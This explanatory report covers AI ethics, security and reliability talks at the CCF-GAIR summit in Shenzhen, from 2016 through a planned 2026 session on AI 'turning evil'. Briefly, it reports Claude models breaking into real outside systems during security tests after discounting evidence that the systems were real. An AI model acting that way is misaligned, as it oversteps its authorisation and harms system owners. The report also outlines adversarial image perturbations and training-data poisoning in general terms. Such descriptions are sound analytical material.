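# AI ethics, governance and security at the CCF-GAIR summit in Shenzhen

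## What is the CCF-GAIR summit, and who runs it?

CCF-GAIR, the Global Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Summit, is a Chinese conference where university researchers, company executives and investors discuss artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. It first met in Shenzhen in August 2016. CCF stands for the China Computer Federation, a scholarly computing society that sponsored the early editions. Later editions are called just GAIR. Leiphone, a Chinese technology news site, has hosted the event from the start and has written most of the publicly available material about it.

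Eight editions took place between 2016 and 2025, and the organisers plan a ninth for 18 and 19 December 2026. Most of the programme covers technology and its markets, but some speakers have discussed ethics and governance. Ethics here means what people should and should not do with AI systems. Governance means the laws, standards and institutions that a society or company uses to settle such questions and enforce the answers.

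### The founders and their aim

Four people founded the summit, according to Leiphone's *首批嘉宾公布*, the December 2026 announcement of the ninth edition's first guests. Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, chaired the CCF at the time and now directs Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. Xu Yangsheng is president of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen (CUHK-Shenzhen). Zhu Xiaorui was then a professor at the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology and now heads GAIR Institute. Lin Jun founded Leiphone and writes books on the history of technology. The founders' positions largely explain why a learned society, a university and a news site later divided the work of running the summit.

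The summer of 2016 was a good time to start such an event because AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to Leiphone's ten-year retrospective from December 2026, *大湾区最大 AI 顶会十年回顾*, Gao told the first audience that academia and industry had too few channels for talking to each other. Leiphone describes the first edition as an attempt to build a bridge between the two. That description came ten years later, but it fits the 2016 website. On CCF-GAIR's *Global AI and Robotics Conference* page, the organisers promised discussion of AI, robots, drones and autonomous driving among academics, business leaders, start-ups and venture capitalists.

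The summit's industry guests included investors and companies seeking investment. Before the first summit, Leiphone planned to visit hundreds of Chinese AI and robotics companies and, with investors' help, choose a "Top 25" of growing firms to attend as guests. The guest list included professors from Oxford and Carnegie Mellon, executives from Baidu and the drone maker DJI, and more than a dozen investors.

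### Sponsor and host

The summit's English pages describe it as "sponsored" by the CCF and "hosted" by Leiphone. The Chinese terms are more exact. *香港中文大学(深圳)张大鹏教授:生物特征识别的新进展* (黄, 2019), a Leiphone write-up of a talk on fingerprint and palm-print recognition, uses both. The CCF was the *zhuban* (主办), the body in whose name an event is held, and Leiphone was a *chengban* (承办), an organisation that runs it. "Sponsored" therefore need not mean that the CCF paid.

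The CCF did more than lend its name to the summit. In 2017 Gao, then CCF chairman, chaired the steering committee, and Du Zide, the CCF's secretary general, sat on it, according to the committee list on that year's CCF-GAIR website. But CCF-GAIR was probably never the society's main gathering. The CCF has its own congress, the China National Computer Congress, for which more than 12,000 people registered in October 2025, according to Harbin Institute of Technology's *Top scholars gathered to attend the international event* (2025).

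Leiphone's staff sold the tickets, answered enquiries and looked for commercial partners. The site's Chinese name used to be written 雷锋网 and is now written 雷峰网, so old coverage may appear under the earlier spelling.

Leiphone hosted the summit alone in 2016. The organisers' notice for July 2017 on Huodongjia, an event-listing site, names CUHK-Shenzhen as co-host. The two hosted again in 2018 with backing from the government of Shenzhen's Bao'an district, according to that year's CCF-GAIR website. By 2019 the official backer was the city government. Xu, the president of CUHK-Shenzhen, was general chair of the summit that year, according to the CCF-GAIR committee page, which also lists the roles of Gao, Zhu and Lin.

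### When the CCF's name disappeared

The CCF was still the sponsor in August 2020. 陈 (2020), *京东副总裁何晓冬:GPT-3后,人机对话与交互何去何从?*, a report of a talk by a vice president of the online retailer JD.com, lists the CCF as sponsor (*zhuban*) and CUHK-Shenzhen and Leiphone as joint hosts. The organisers' text for the 2023 edition, carried by Huodongjia, lists GAIR Institute, Leiphone, the publisher World Scientific and the consultancy Kotler, but not the CCF or CUHK-Shenzhen. The list ends with a Chinese word meaning "and others", so the omission doesn't prove that the CCF had left, but it would have been odd to omit the founding sponsor if it were still involved.

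The change appears to have happened between August 2020 and August 2023, though it remains unclear who organised the 2021 edition. Neither the CCF nor Leiphone seems to have announced a break or given a reason. Leiphone's 2026 announcement mentions the CCF only as the society that Gao chaired ten years earlier.

Some of the people stayed. According to the current GAIR website, Gao chairs the steering committee for 2026, and Zhu co-chairs the organising committee with Wang Yafeng, Leiphone's general manager. The site's code still includes the keywords "CCF-GAIR" and "CCF", but these look like leftovers from older versions and are little evidence of sponsorship. Leiphone's article tags also show the change of name. The collection under the old tag, *CCF-GAIR资讯*, leads with a talk from 2020, while coverage of the 2025 edition is tagged GAIR.

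| Edition | When and where | Organisers named |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12–13 August 2016, Shenzhen | CCF (sponsor); Leiphone (host) |
| 2nd | 7–9 July 2017, Shenzhen | CCF (sponsor); Leiphone and CUHK-Shenzhen (hosts) |
| 3rd | 2018, Shenzhen | CCF (sponsor); Leiphone and CUHK-Shenzhen (hosts) |
| 4th | 12–14 July 2019, Shenzhen | CCF (sponsor); Leiphone and CUHK-Shenzhen (hosts) |
| 5th | 7–9 August 2020, Shenzhen | CCF (sponsor); Leiphone and CUHK-Shenzhen (hosts) |
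| 6th | 2021, Shenzhen | unclear |
| 7th | 14–15 August 2023, Singapore | GAIR Institute, Leiphone, World Scientific, Kotler and others |
| 8th | December 2025, Shenzhen | unclear |
| 9th (planned) | 18–19 December 2026, Shenzhen | unclear |

The summit took place every year from 2016 to 2021 but not every year after that, although the organisers' 2023 text describes it as yearly since 2016. Leiphone's year-by-year account in the retrospective lists no edition for 2022 or 2024, and it describes 2023 as a trip abroad and 2025 as a return to Shenzhen.

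### How big is it?

Every attendance figure comes from the organisers, and the figures are hard to compare. Leiphone later wrote that "three hundred-odd" people crowded into one hall in 2016, and the same article says there were more than 200 speakers that year. Both could be true if the hall held only part of the crowd, but the 2016 website lists only about fifty guests besides the committee. Before the 2019 summit, the organisers said they expected "more than 3,000 people" in a note on the CCF-GAIR website warning ticket buyers that there were no reserved seats. For Singapore in 2023, they expected more than 500.

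The 2026 website advertises over 2,000 participants and an online audience in the tens of millions. It divides the participants into more than 1,000 executives and officials, more than 700 scholars, and more than 300 investors and journalists. Those three groups add up to at least 2,000, which leaves little room for engineers or students and suggests that the figures were rounded for publicity. The 2023 text is inconsistent, counting 40 academicians among past guests in its Chinese half and 45 in its English half. These problems don't make the summit small or obscure, but nobody outside the organising team has shown how many people heard any particular talk.

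### Forums, tracks and the word *anquan*

A typical edition has a plenary main forum and parallel tracks (专场), each on a single subject. There were five tracks in 2017, eleven in 2018 and thirteen in 2019.

The line between forum and track is not strict. In 2019 the biometrics researcher Zhang Dapeng spoke in the main hall, in a session on forty years of Chinese AI that the organisers counted as one of the thirteen tracks. A track's subject is also only a rough guide to what people discussed there. A speaker in a session on medical robots may well raise the law or the danger of accidents, so counting tracks with "ethics" or "security" in the title will miss some relevant talks.

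Programmes also change before the summit. One version of the 2019 website listed nine tracks and another listed thirteen, the number CUHK-Shenzhen (2019) gave in a news item afterwards. The English can also be unclear. The shorter list includes a track called "Wise Information Technology of 120", which refers to China's ambulance number. It seems to be the track that the longer list calls "AI Medical Services".

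This matters most for the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which can mean either safety or security. Safety is protection from accidental harm, such as a robot arm striking a worker, while security is protection from deliberate harm, such as a hacker taking control of the arm. Chinese speakers can specify which they mean, but the meaning is often unclear in a short title. On Leiphone's own site, the web address for the section on government and corporate *anquan* contains the word "security", and the one for industrial *anquan* contains "safety". In the retrospective, Leiphone uses *anquan* when it discusses robots that might injure people.

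The 2018 programme had a track with the English title "AI Security", which could mean defending AI systems against attack, using AI to catch attackers, preventing accidents, or some mixture. It could also refer to guarding and surveillance, because a related Chinese word for these, *anfang* (安防), is also translated as "security". Leiphone, for example, has a section on "smart *anfang*" under smart cities, with "smartsecurity" in its web address. The only way to tell what a session covered is to look at the talks.

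### Leiphone as host and reporter

Most of those talks are on record only because Leiphone published them. Its collection of articles under the newer tag, *GAIR资讯*, includes a report on the opening of the December 2025 edition, a long round-up of the first day, accounts of panel discussions and write-ups of single speeches.

However, the articles are edited. Huang presents the text of Zhang's 2019 talk as complete and thanks him for revising and confirming it. Chen writes that the editors tidied the 2020 JD.com talk without changing its meaning. That article is now on a different website, but it came from AI科技评论, Leiphone's own AI column, so it isn't an independent record. A speaker's approval makes it safer to attribute the argument to that speaker, but it also gives the speaker a chance to soften or drop remarks, and readers can't see where that happened. Slides might settle some doubts,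 but in 2019 the organisers left the copyright with the speakers and let them decide whether to release anything.

Leiphone also has tickets to sell. A paragraph in the middle of the retrospective gives a contact for reaching the guests and explains how to register. One headline in the 2025 coverage announces, with an exclamation mark, that a newly elected fellow of an engineering society is coming to "Leiphone's GAIR conference". Leiphone therefore has good reason to choose remarks that have aged well and to leave out dull sessions and quarrels. Its articles are decent evidence that someone made an argument on stage, but poor evidence of how the audience took it or of what other speakers said that day that Leiphone left out.

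There are few accounts from elsewhere, and most are thin. CUHK-Shenzhen, a co-host, repeats the summit's publicity nearly word for word in its report on the 2019 event. Its headline places the event at the university, although the summit's website directed visitors to the Shangri-La Hotel. *An Age Of Ambition*, from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, opens with the 2016 summit but is about the country's AI market. *【热议】二十位国内外大拿,全球人工智能与机器人峰会上都讲了什么* (苏, 2016) is more useful. It summarizes the speeches at the first summit and appeared on another site within days.

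Su's 2016 digest supports Leiphone's retrospective on at least one point. Both report that Xu Yangsheng divided a robot's abilities into perception, cognition and action. Su includes Xu's example: feeling that the wind is cold is perception, deciding whether to put on more clothes is cognition, and putting them on is action. Su also reports Xu saying that the age of intelligent machines would come and that it was still early, a caution missing from Leiphone's passage on the same speech.

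## Which editions held sessions on AI ethics, governance or security?

Only the 2018 and 2026 programmes definitely include a session on AI ethics, governance or security. The 2018 summit had a track called "AI Security", and an international session on how to keep AI from turning evil is planned for 2026. The published programmes for 2016, 2017 and 2019 list no such sessions. No full list of sessions was found for the other four editions.

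| Edition | Theme | Tracks | Session on ethics, governance, safety or security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Bringing academia and industry together | Four fields: AI, robots, drones, autonomous driving | None listed |
| 2017 | Putting AI to use in industry | Five: computer vision and language processing; autonomous driving; medical robots; financial technology; robots and automation | None listed |
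| 2018 | No theme found | Eleven: language processing; computer vision; bionic robots; financial technology; autonomous driving; internet of things; AI Security; business uses of robots; "AI+"; AI chips; ventures | Listed: "AI Security" |
| 2019 | Forty years of AI in China | Thirteen: the frontier of AI; forty years of Chinese AI; robots; transport; 5G and connected devices; AI chips; finance; brain-like computing; smart cities; smart business; education; medical services; visual intelligence in cities | None listed |
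| 2020 | "New AI infrastructure, new opportunities for industry" | Sixteen, few of them identified | Programme not found |
| 2021 | Home-grown innovation and digital transformation | Unknown | Programme not found |
| 2023 | Large AI models | Eight forums, not identified | Programme not found |
| 2025 | World models, data for robots, Chinese-made computing power | Unknown | Programme not found |
| 2026 (planned) | "AIR 十年之约", roughly "AIR: a ten-year promise" | Five forums: world models; robot "brains" and data; spatial intelligence and multimodal AI; causal intelligence; preventing AI from turning evil | Listed: the international session |

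The summit may well have held a session on ethics or security in any of the four years marked "Programme not found". The organisers did publish an agenda in 2025, at least, since Leiphone's announcement of the 2026 guests links to an article about it. Most of the themes in the table come from Leiphone's ten-year retrospective, so they partly reflect what the site's editors found important afterwards.

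Only two of the 34 tracks named in the programmes for 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2026 have a title about security or the dangers of AI. The subject may be less rare than this suggests, because the 2020 and 2023 editions had another 24 sessions, and the subjects of most of those are unclear.

### The first two programmes

CCF-GAIR's website listed no session on safety or regulation for the 2016 summit. It presented all four of that year's fields as areas for discussing trends and future development. Speakers may still have discussed accidents, since three of the fields (robots, drones and self-driving cars) involved machines that can injure people.

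The following year's guest list included people with an obvious connection to security. Yan Shuicheng was chief scientist of 360, a Chinese company best known for its antivirus software. Shao Zhong directed Yale's FLINT Lab, which works on proving mathematically that software does what its designers intended. CCF-GAIR lists their jobs but not the subjects of their talks, so the list is only weak evidence that they spoke about security. Yan, for example, is a computer vision researcher and could easily have spoken about image recognition.

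In 2017, none of the five tracks had ethics in its title either, but Yang Guangzhong, who works on medical robots, raised legal and ethical questions about their use.

### The AI Security track of 2018

In 2018 the summit more than doubled its number of tracks and added one on AI Security. CCF-GAIR's website lists it between the tracks on the internet of things and business uses of robots, but doesn't name any speakers, employers or talks. No report of the session has been found.

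A report on the security track may still exist, since Leiphone's AI column covered other talks from that year, including one by Zhao Jun of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on extracting events from text. Such a report could be hard to find because its Chinese title is unknown.

Without the talks, it is unclear what the title "AI Security" means. It may refer to attacks on AI systems, such as putting stickers on a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Researchers were worried about the weakness that such attacks exploit. According to Leiphone, Ma Yi, then a professor at Berkeley, criticised neural networks at the same summit for being sensitive to changes in their input. But nothing connects Ma with the AI Security track.

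The track could also have been about attacks that use AI, such as software that writes convincing fraudulent emails, or about using AI to detect attacks. Either topic would have suited an audience of executives and investors, since companies pay for protection against fraud and hacking, but this is only a guess based on who the audience was.

The other main possibility is that the security track dealt with accidents. The 2018 programme did cover that subject, because the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis discussed how to design autonomous systems safely. However, Leiphone describes his talk alongside two critical talks about AI's limits and does not connect it with the security track.

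Leiphone's retrospective offers weak evidence that the AI Security track did not cover accidents. Its part on safety, ethics and responsibility is mostly about robots that could hurt people. That part draws on speakers from 2017 and 2018 but never mentions the track, though it would have been an obvious place to quote the track if it had dealt with dangerous robots. But the article favours famous speakers, such as Sifakis, who has a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. It may have left out less celebrated people who said something relevant.

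The track did not return in 2019. CCF-GAIR's final list of thirteen tracks has none on security, ethics or governance. The earlier list on its website has none either, although that list names only eight of its nine tracks.

The organisers reshuffled much of the programme that year, so the loss of the security track does not show that they thought security was unimportant. Language processing and bionic robots also lost their own tracks, while chips, finance and transport kept theirs in some form. If the 2018 session was really about guarding and surveillance, some of its subject matter could have moved into the new track on visual intelligence in cities, but there is no direct evidence for that.

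The 2019 organisers said they would consider the future of Chinese AI under a "complex international situation". That could have led to some discussion of governance, though the phrase probably referred more to trade and technology disputes than to rules for AI. CUHK-Shenzhen reported that the economist James Heckman gave a keynote on measuring and developing children's skills in China. A talk on law or ethics could also have fit a programme that included topics outside technology, but nothing in the list of tracks suggests there was one.

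### The gaps from 2020 to 2025

The theme in 2020 came from "new infrastructure", a Chinese policy term for investment in areas such as 5G networks, data centres and AI. According to a June Leiphone headline, the summit would have sixteen tracks. Other headlines mention smart cities, transport and the industrial internet, meaning factories with connected machines. One is about how far away smart cities are in the context of epidemics and floods, which concerns the use of AI to protect the public rather than the dangers of AI.

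Privacy was also on the programme. Yang Qiang talked about federated learning, which lets organisations train a shared model without pooling their raw data. It is unclear whether the subject had its own track.

One named session, the track on the frontier of AI, included a talk by JD.com's He Xiaodong on conversations between people and machines. He gave the example of asking GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, when the Covid-19 pandemic would end and getting the answer 31 December 2023. He was concerned less about the date than about the lack of evidence for it, because people had no reason to believe an answer the model couldn't support.

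The same talk included material suited to an ethics session. JD.com wanted its sales chatbots to learn persuasive techniques from the best human salespeople. In one example, a customer complained about the price of a television for his parents. The chatbot was meant to work out that he had not refused to buy it, explain why it suited them and perhaps offer a discount. The company also considered having chatbots contact customers who had gone quiet. He Xiaodong treated these as technical and commercial problems. Chen's write-up includes nothing on whether customers should know they are talking to a machine, or how hard it should be allowed to push them.

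For 2021, only Leiphone's short description of the theme is available. Its phrase "home-grown innovation" suggests an interest in China's technological independence, which is partly a matter of government policy, but does not show whether anyone discussed rules for AI.

The organisers' text on Huodongjia lists four themes for the 2023 Singapore edition: the people who had contributed most to large models, infrastructure for the GPT era, the remaking of traditional industries and academic disciplines, and new businesses based on generative AI. All four are about building or using the technology. The eight forums under those themes may have been broader, but the text does not name them.

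Coverage of the December 2025 edition also focuses mainly on technology and business. GAIR headlines on Leiphone deal with computing power, data for robots, the future of universities and robots that handle fabric in clothing production. One article is about whether the AI industry is in a bubble, and cites idle computing capacity and AI agents that are too similar. None of these headlines mentions safety or ethics. Leiphone's introduction to the first day refers in very general terms to AI reshaping education, industry and "even civilisation".

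### The session planned for December 2026

Leiphone announced five forums for the ninth edition on 4 December 2026. Four have technical subjects, including world models (AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change) and causal intelligence (reasoning about cause and effect). The fifth is an international session whose title is about preventing AI from *heihua* (黑化, roughly "turning evil").

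*Heihua* literally means "turning black". It is slang, used in discussions of comics, television and games, for a good or harmless character turning evil. "Going over to the dark side" is a closer translation than "going dark", which in English usually means falling silent or cutting off contact.

Leiphone puts the word in quotation marks and does not explain it. It could refer to a model that picks up unintended harmful aims during training, or to a system that users or attackers corrupt later. Microsoft's chatbot Tay would be an example of the second, since it began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016, after users provoked it. A looser reading would include people using AI for crime, although "bad" would then describe the person rather than the AI.

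One drawback of the slang is that it makes AI sound like a character that can lose its conscience. A robot can injure someone because a sensor fails, and a model can give dangerous advice because of a mistake in its training, without anything like an evil intention. The speakers will determine whether the session takes the metaphor seriously or just uses it to attract an audience.

The announcement's text does not name the session's speakers. It lists Yang Shiqiang, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, as conference chair, but does not say he will take part in this session. GAIR's website adds two programme chairs, Zou Yuexian of Peking University's Shenzhen graduate school and Wang Zhi of Tsinghua. Nothing shows which of them, if any, proposed the subject. "International" presumably means that some speakers will come from abroad, but the announcement names no countries or institutions.

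The new title is much more specific than "AI Security", used in 2018. It presents AI itself as the source of the danger and implies that the AI behaved acceptably at first, which sounds closer to safety than to security.

The subjects could still overlap. An attacker may make a previously well-behaved system act badly by slipping harmful examples into its training data, and an expert on such attacks would have fitted into either session. The new session should also be easier to notice, because it is one of five forums instead of one of eleven tracks. No talks are available from either session, so they can't be compared in much more detail.

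It is also unclear whether the session is about robots or mainly about chatbots and software agents. Leiphone says that the guests will explore "physical intelligence", and most of the other forums concern machines that perceive or act in the physical world. The retrospective, published the same day, says that robots should recognise when something is wrong, stop in time and hand control to a person. That passage does not mention the coming session, although another part of the article promotes the session on robot data.

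The session had plenty of recent material to draw on. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. In July, China News Service had run an article on experts discussing how to make AI do good, under the headline *人工智能安全风险凸显* ("AI safety risks become prominent"). The headline does not mention the incidents, and Anthropic did not begin disclosing them until 30 July. Leiphone's announcement does not link the session to either the assessment or the article.

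## What did speakers say about reliability and responsibility?

Yang Guangzhong in 2017 and Zhang Bo, Joseph Sifakis and Ma Yi in 2018 gave the summit's best-known talks on how AI can go wrong. No report from the time has been found for any of the four talks, and Leiphone's retrospective gives each only a few lines. The speakers explain their reasons more fully in their papers and lecture abstracts, but these aren't records of what they said on stage.

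### Zhang Bo on why AI had succeeded

In his 2018 talk, "Towards real AI", Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence discussed four successes: Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov; Watson, IBM's quiz-show winner; image-recognition programs trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs; and AlphaGo. According to Leiphone, he argued that such systems generally depended on conditions that the real world seldom offers.

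AlphaGo, for example, had plenty of data, because it learned from records of strong players' games and then from games against itself. Its information was certain, with no chance or sensor error, and complete, because both players see the whole board. The setting was static, since the rules never change and the board changes only when somebody moves. Finally, AlphaGo had a single task in a limited field. It could play Go, but it couldn't play chess or pick up a stone.

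Operating a delivery robot on a pavement is much harder. A child may be hidden behind a parked van, a puddle may look like solid ground on camera, and roadworks may appear overnight.

Zhang's list describes past successes, which doesn't prove that AI must fail without those conditions. By 2018, researchers had already relaxed one of them, the need for complete information. *人工智能的回顾与展望* (Wu Fei, Yang Chunhua, Lan Xuguang and colleagues, 2018), a review that Gao Wen co-wrote, also contrasted AlphaGo's closed world with real decisions, but noted that poker programs could cope with incomplete information.

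Zhang also said that people constantly make small mistakes but avoid big ones, while machines avoid small mistakes and then make a huge one. This isn't literally true, since people crash cars and chatbots often get small things wrong, but it does show why average accuracy can mislead. Suppose one system makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 jobs, and each mistake costs 10 yuan. Another makes only one mistake in 10,000 jobs, but it costs a million yuan. The second system is more accurate but does a thousand times as much damage.

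His remedy was to combine data with knowledge. In *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Towards third-generation AI"), Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020) described symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules, as the first generation and neural networks, which learn from examples, as the second. They argued that each imitates only one side of the human mind and that safe, reliable AI needs both. In a hospital, for instance, a neural network might read a patient's wristband while a written rule forbids giving a drug to anyone whose name isn't on the prescription. The rule applies even in situations missing from the training data. However, it doesn't help if the network misreads the name, and people have never managed to write enough rules to cover ordinary life.

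Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University addressed the same problem at the 2020 summit, where he spoke about abductive learning. Roughly, a program using this method guesses what its data show, checks the guesses against known rules and revises any that conflict with them.

### Zhang's conditions in late 2026

The single-task condition no longer holds, because one model can now write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems. AI agents, which carry out long jobs with little supervision, can also look for missing information and adjust when a file or web page changes. Yin Qi, chairman of the Chinese AI company StepFun, said in July 2026 that AI had gone from working for seconds to working independently for tens of hours (凤凰网科技, 2026, *图灵奖得主重磅发言*).

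Yin sells AI, but independent measurements also show fast progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reported that public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. These were mostly software tasks with answers that evaluators can check.

When answers can be checked, AI regains some of the certainty that AlphaGo had. Mathematics is even closer to Zhang's conditions, because the rules are complete and nothing changes while the program works. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who spoke at the same event as Yin, said that current AI could not discover knowledge of its own. Mathematical results from the following months contradict him. For example, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October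 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. But such proofs don't refute Zhang, who was talking about open and changing surroundings.

In *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), an interview on the Chinese technology news site 智东西, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said that robots could already do specific jobs such as carrying and gripping objects. Robots that can handle any situation need a general model of the physical world, which he thought was at an early stage. He expected robots to reach human level in everyday work within two or three years.

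Mistakes are not rare for an agent that fails at half of its longest tasks, but the warning about large errors still applies. During tests in 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems after discounting evidence that those systems were real.

*可信能力将成为AI下一个“决胜点”* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) claims more generally that AI based on statistical prediction can never be 100% accurate and that agents may always do something unpredictable. The same is true of people, so this is a weak argument against using AI, but a better one for limiting how much harm an agent can do before somebody notices.

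### Ma Yi on size and sensitivity

Ma Yi complained in 2018 that neural networks are too sensitive to changes in their input, partly because a tiny change may cause a large error. An image classifier combines evidence from many thousands of pixels. If an attacker changes each pixel by an amount too small to see, but always in the direction that favours the wrong answer, the changes add up, and the program may classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

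Ma also thought the field was too keen on big models, and he wanted simpler algorithms that people could explain. His research suggests why he connected simplicity with reliability. *Low-dimensional Structures and Deep Models for High-dimensional Data* (Ma, 2018), the abstract of a lecture at Tsinghua that August, describes ways to find simple structure in complicated data, even if some of the data are badly corrupted. Photographs of one face under different lights may have a million pixels each, but a few numbers describing the light can account for most of the differences between them. A program that looks for those numbers can ignore pixels that don't fit, and mathematicians can sometimes prove how much corruption it will tolerate.

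Simplicity alone doesn't protect a classifier from attack. The same trick can fool a program that just multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which is about as simple as a classifier can be. The protection in Ma's methods comes from the structure, so it only works when the data have that structure.

His criticism of size has held up less well, since much of AI's progress since 2018 has come from training larger models on more data. Some researchers have continued to make it. Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent Chinese AI researcher, argued in January 2025 that China should also explore "small data" and models of human thinking (Yuan, 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*).

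The demand for explanations is a separate matter, because a larger model can be much more capable without being any easier to understand. Ma was still pursuing explainable AI in January 2024, when CUHK-Shenzhen advertised his lecture on moving AI from "black-box to white-box", or from systems with hidden workings to ones people can follow.

### Sifakis on proving that a machine is safe

Leiphone reports Joseph Sifakis saying in 2018 that safety and reliability had to be part of the design of autonomous systems, especially self-driving cars and industrial robots. He did not think good performance was enough to show that such a system was safe. He had spent much of his career on ways to prove these properties. According to a lecture notice from 哈工大 (2021), the Harbin Institute of Technology, he independently came up with model checking in 1981 and shared the 2007 Turing Award for his work on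 it. In model checking, a computer checks every state that a model of a system can reach for violations of the requirements. Engineers use it on chips and communication protocols.

Leiphone gives the subject of Sifakis's talk as designing autonomous systems in the age of the internet of things. This is almost the title of a paper he published in June 2018, so the paper is probably a good guide to his reasons. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) distinguishes optimisation from trustworthiness. Optimisation is about performance and the efficient use of time, memory and energy. A trustworthy system behaves as expected despite programming errors, broken parts, careless or hostile users, and surprises in its surroundings.

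Engineers can improve performance by running experiments and adjusting settings, but Sifakis argued that they can't improve safety this way. One difficulty is that testing alone can't confirm that a new aircraft design meets the reliability standard, which he put at about one failure per billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 114 years to log that many hours.

Formal verification replaces some of that testing with mathematics. For example, a warehouse robot that must never hit a shelf might have a top speed of 2 metres per second, react within half a second, and slow by at least 2 metres per second every second when braking. Its stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is speed, *t* is reaction time and *a* is the braking rate. At top speed, with the slowest reaction and weakest braking, that is 1 + 1 = 2 metres.

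Driving more slowly, reacting faster or braking harder can only shorten the stopping distance. If the robot always detects a shelf from at least 2.5 metres away and then brakes, it will stop with at least half a metre to spare. This guarantee holds for every speed up to the limit, while a tester could try only some of them.

However, the proof depends on its assumptions, including that the floor is dry. If oil on the floor halves the braking, the stopping distance at top speed rises to 3 metres and the robot hits the shelf, even though the mathematics is still correct.

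Neural networks are much harder to verify. If the robot uses one to recognise people, somebody would first have to define exactly which patterns of pixels show a person, and engineers use neural networks for the job largely because they lack such a definition. There are also too many cases to check one by one. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given image, so 100 units allow up to 2^100 combinations, a number with 31 digits. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, but large networks have far more than 100 units.

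One way around this is to put a small, verified program between the network and the motors that can brake regardless of the network's output. This fits Sifakis's complaint, in the lecture abstract *Autonomous Systems*, that people debating self-driving cars talked almost entirely about AI and learning. But the small program still needs the shelf's location, and if that comes from a neural network, the difficulty returns.

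A strict demand for proof could also lead to more deaths. Nobody can prove that a human driver is safe, and a ban on self-driving cars that haven't been proven safe might keep out one that would kill fewer people. Sifakis was less strict in his paper than Leiphone's summary suggests. He accepted that designers can't guarantee that even critical systems are free of flaws, and he wrote that the established methods were expensive and worked only for fairly small systems, with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. He wanted machines that adapt to problems while running, and engineers who judge whether a system is trustworthy enough for its purpose.

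He objected to companies abandoning rigour because the benefits looked large, and gave Tesla's monthly software updates as one example. The standards for critical systems require makers to establish safety before sale and forbid later changes, so aircraft makers stockpile enough microprocessors to last about fifty years.

AI may make proofs easier to produce. Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, told a Beijing conference in June 2026 that engineers should write an exact specification, then the program, then a proof that the program meets the specification. He expected AI to do the proving, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026). This is now quite plausible, since OpenAI had a computer-checked version of its local smoothing proof one day after its models found the original.

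Diffie's method is best suited to ordinary software, including software that AI writes. A computer can check a proof about the robot's braking program even if nobody understands the neural network that wrote the program. But people still have to decide what the specification should require and whether it matches the real floor.

The computer scientist He Jifeng wants to go further and use formal methods throughout the development of AI itself, Science and Technology Daily reported in November 2026. The article gives no example of a large model verified in this way. Sifakis was still working on the combination. He lectured in Shenzhen in October 2025 on bringing AI into autonomous systems (Cremin, 2025, *Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis discusses bringing AI into autonomous systems*).

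### Yang Guangzhong on who is in control

Even a well-verified machine will sometimes hurt someone, and somebody then has to take responsibility. Yang Guangzhong, who publishes in English as Guang-Zhong Yang, directed the Hamlyn Centre for Robotic Surgery at Imperial College London when he spoke in 2017. Leiphone reports that he ranked medical robots by how much they do without a doctor and said their legal and ethical use needed more thought.

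He had published such a ranking four months earlier. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) noted that self-driving cars had defined levels of automation but medical robots did not, and proposed six levels for them. The table applies these to a case in which a robot helps sew up a patient's bowel and the seam later leaks. The levels are from the paper, but the last column is only an inference from who controls what, and a court might decide differently.

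| Level | How the sewing works | Who would probably answer for the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The robot copies the surgeon's hand movements | The surgeon for a badly placed stitch; the maker if the robot copied it wrongly |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon sews, and the robot steers the needle away from forbidden areas | Mostly the surgeon; the maker if the guidance was faulty |
| 2: task autonomy | The surgeon marks the seam and watches while the robot sews | The surgeon for a bad choice of seam or for failing to step in; the maker for faulty stitching |
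| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot suggests a plan, the surgeon approves it, and the robot sews without close oversight | The surgeon for approving an obviously bad plan; the maker for faulty planning or stitching |
| 4: high autonomy | The robot decides and operates under supervision, like a trainee surgeon | The maker for the robot's decisions; the surgeon and hospital for poor supervision |
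| 5: full autonomy | The robot does the whole operation alone | The maker, and the hospital that chose to use it |

Yang and colleagues wrote more about regulation than about blame. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine. A robot at Level 5, and possibly at Level 4, would be a device that practises medicine. Yang and colleagues suggested that the FDA could certify the robot's design while the medical profession licensed it to operate, as it licenses human surgeons.

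Tighter rules may also keep smaller companies out. According to one cited survey, bringing a device to market cost an average of about $31 million by the usual route and $94 million by the route for high-risk devices.

A robot's level alone is a poor measure of its danger. Yang and colleagues pointed out that a Level 3 robot in someone's home raises different problems from a Level 3 surgical robot. One operation can also involve several levels. In *自主手术机器人行业研究报告*, a Tsinghua industry report, Zhu Yashu and Liu Bibo (2024) found that autonomous surgical robots mainly did simple, repetitive jobs such as suturing. A surgeon might therefore leave the suturing to a Level 2 robot and do everything else by hand.

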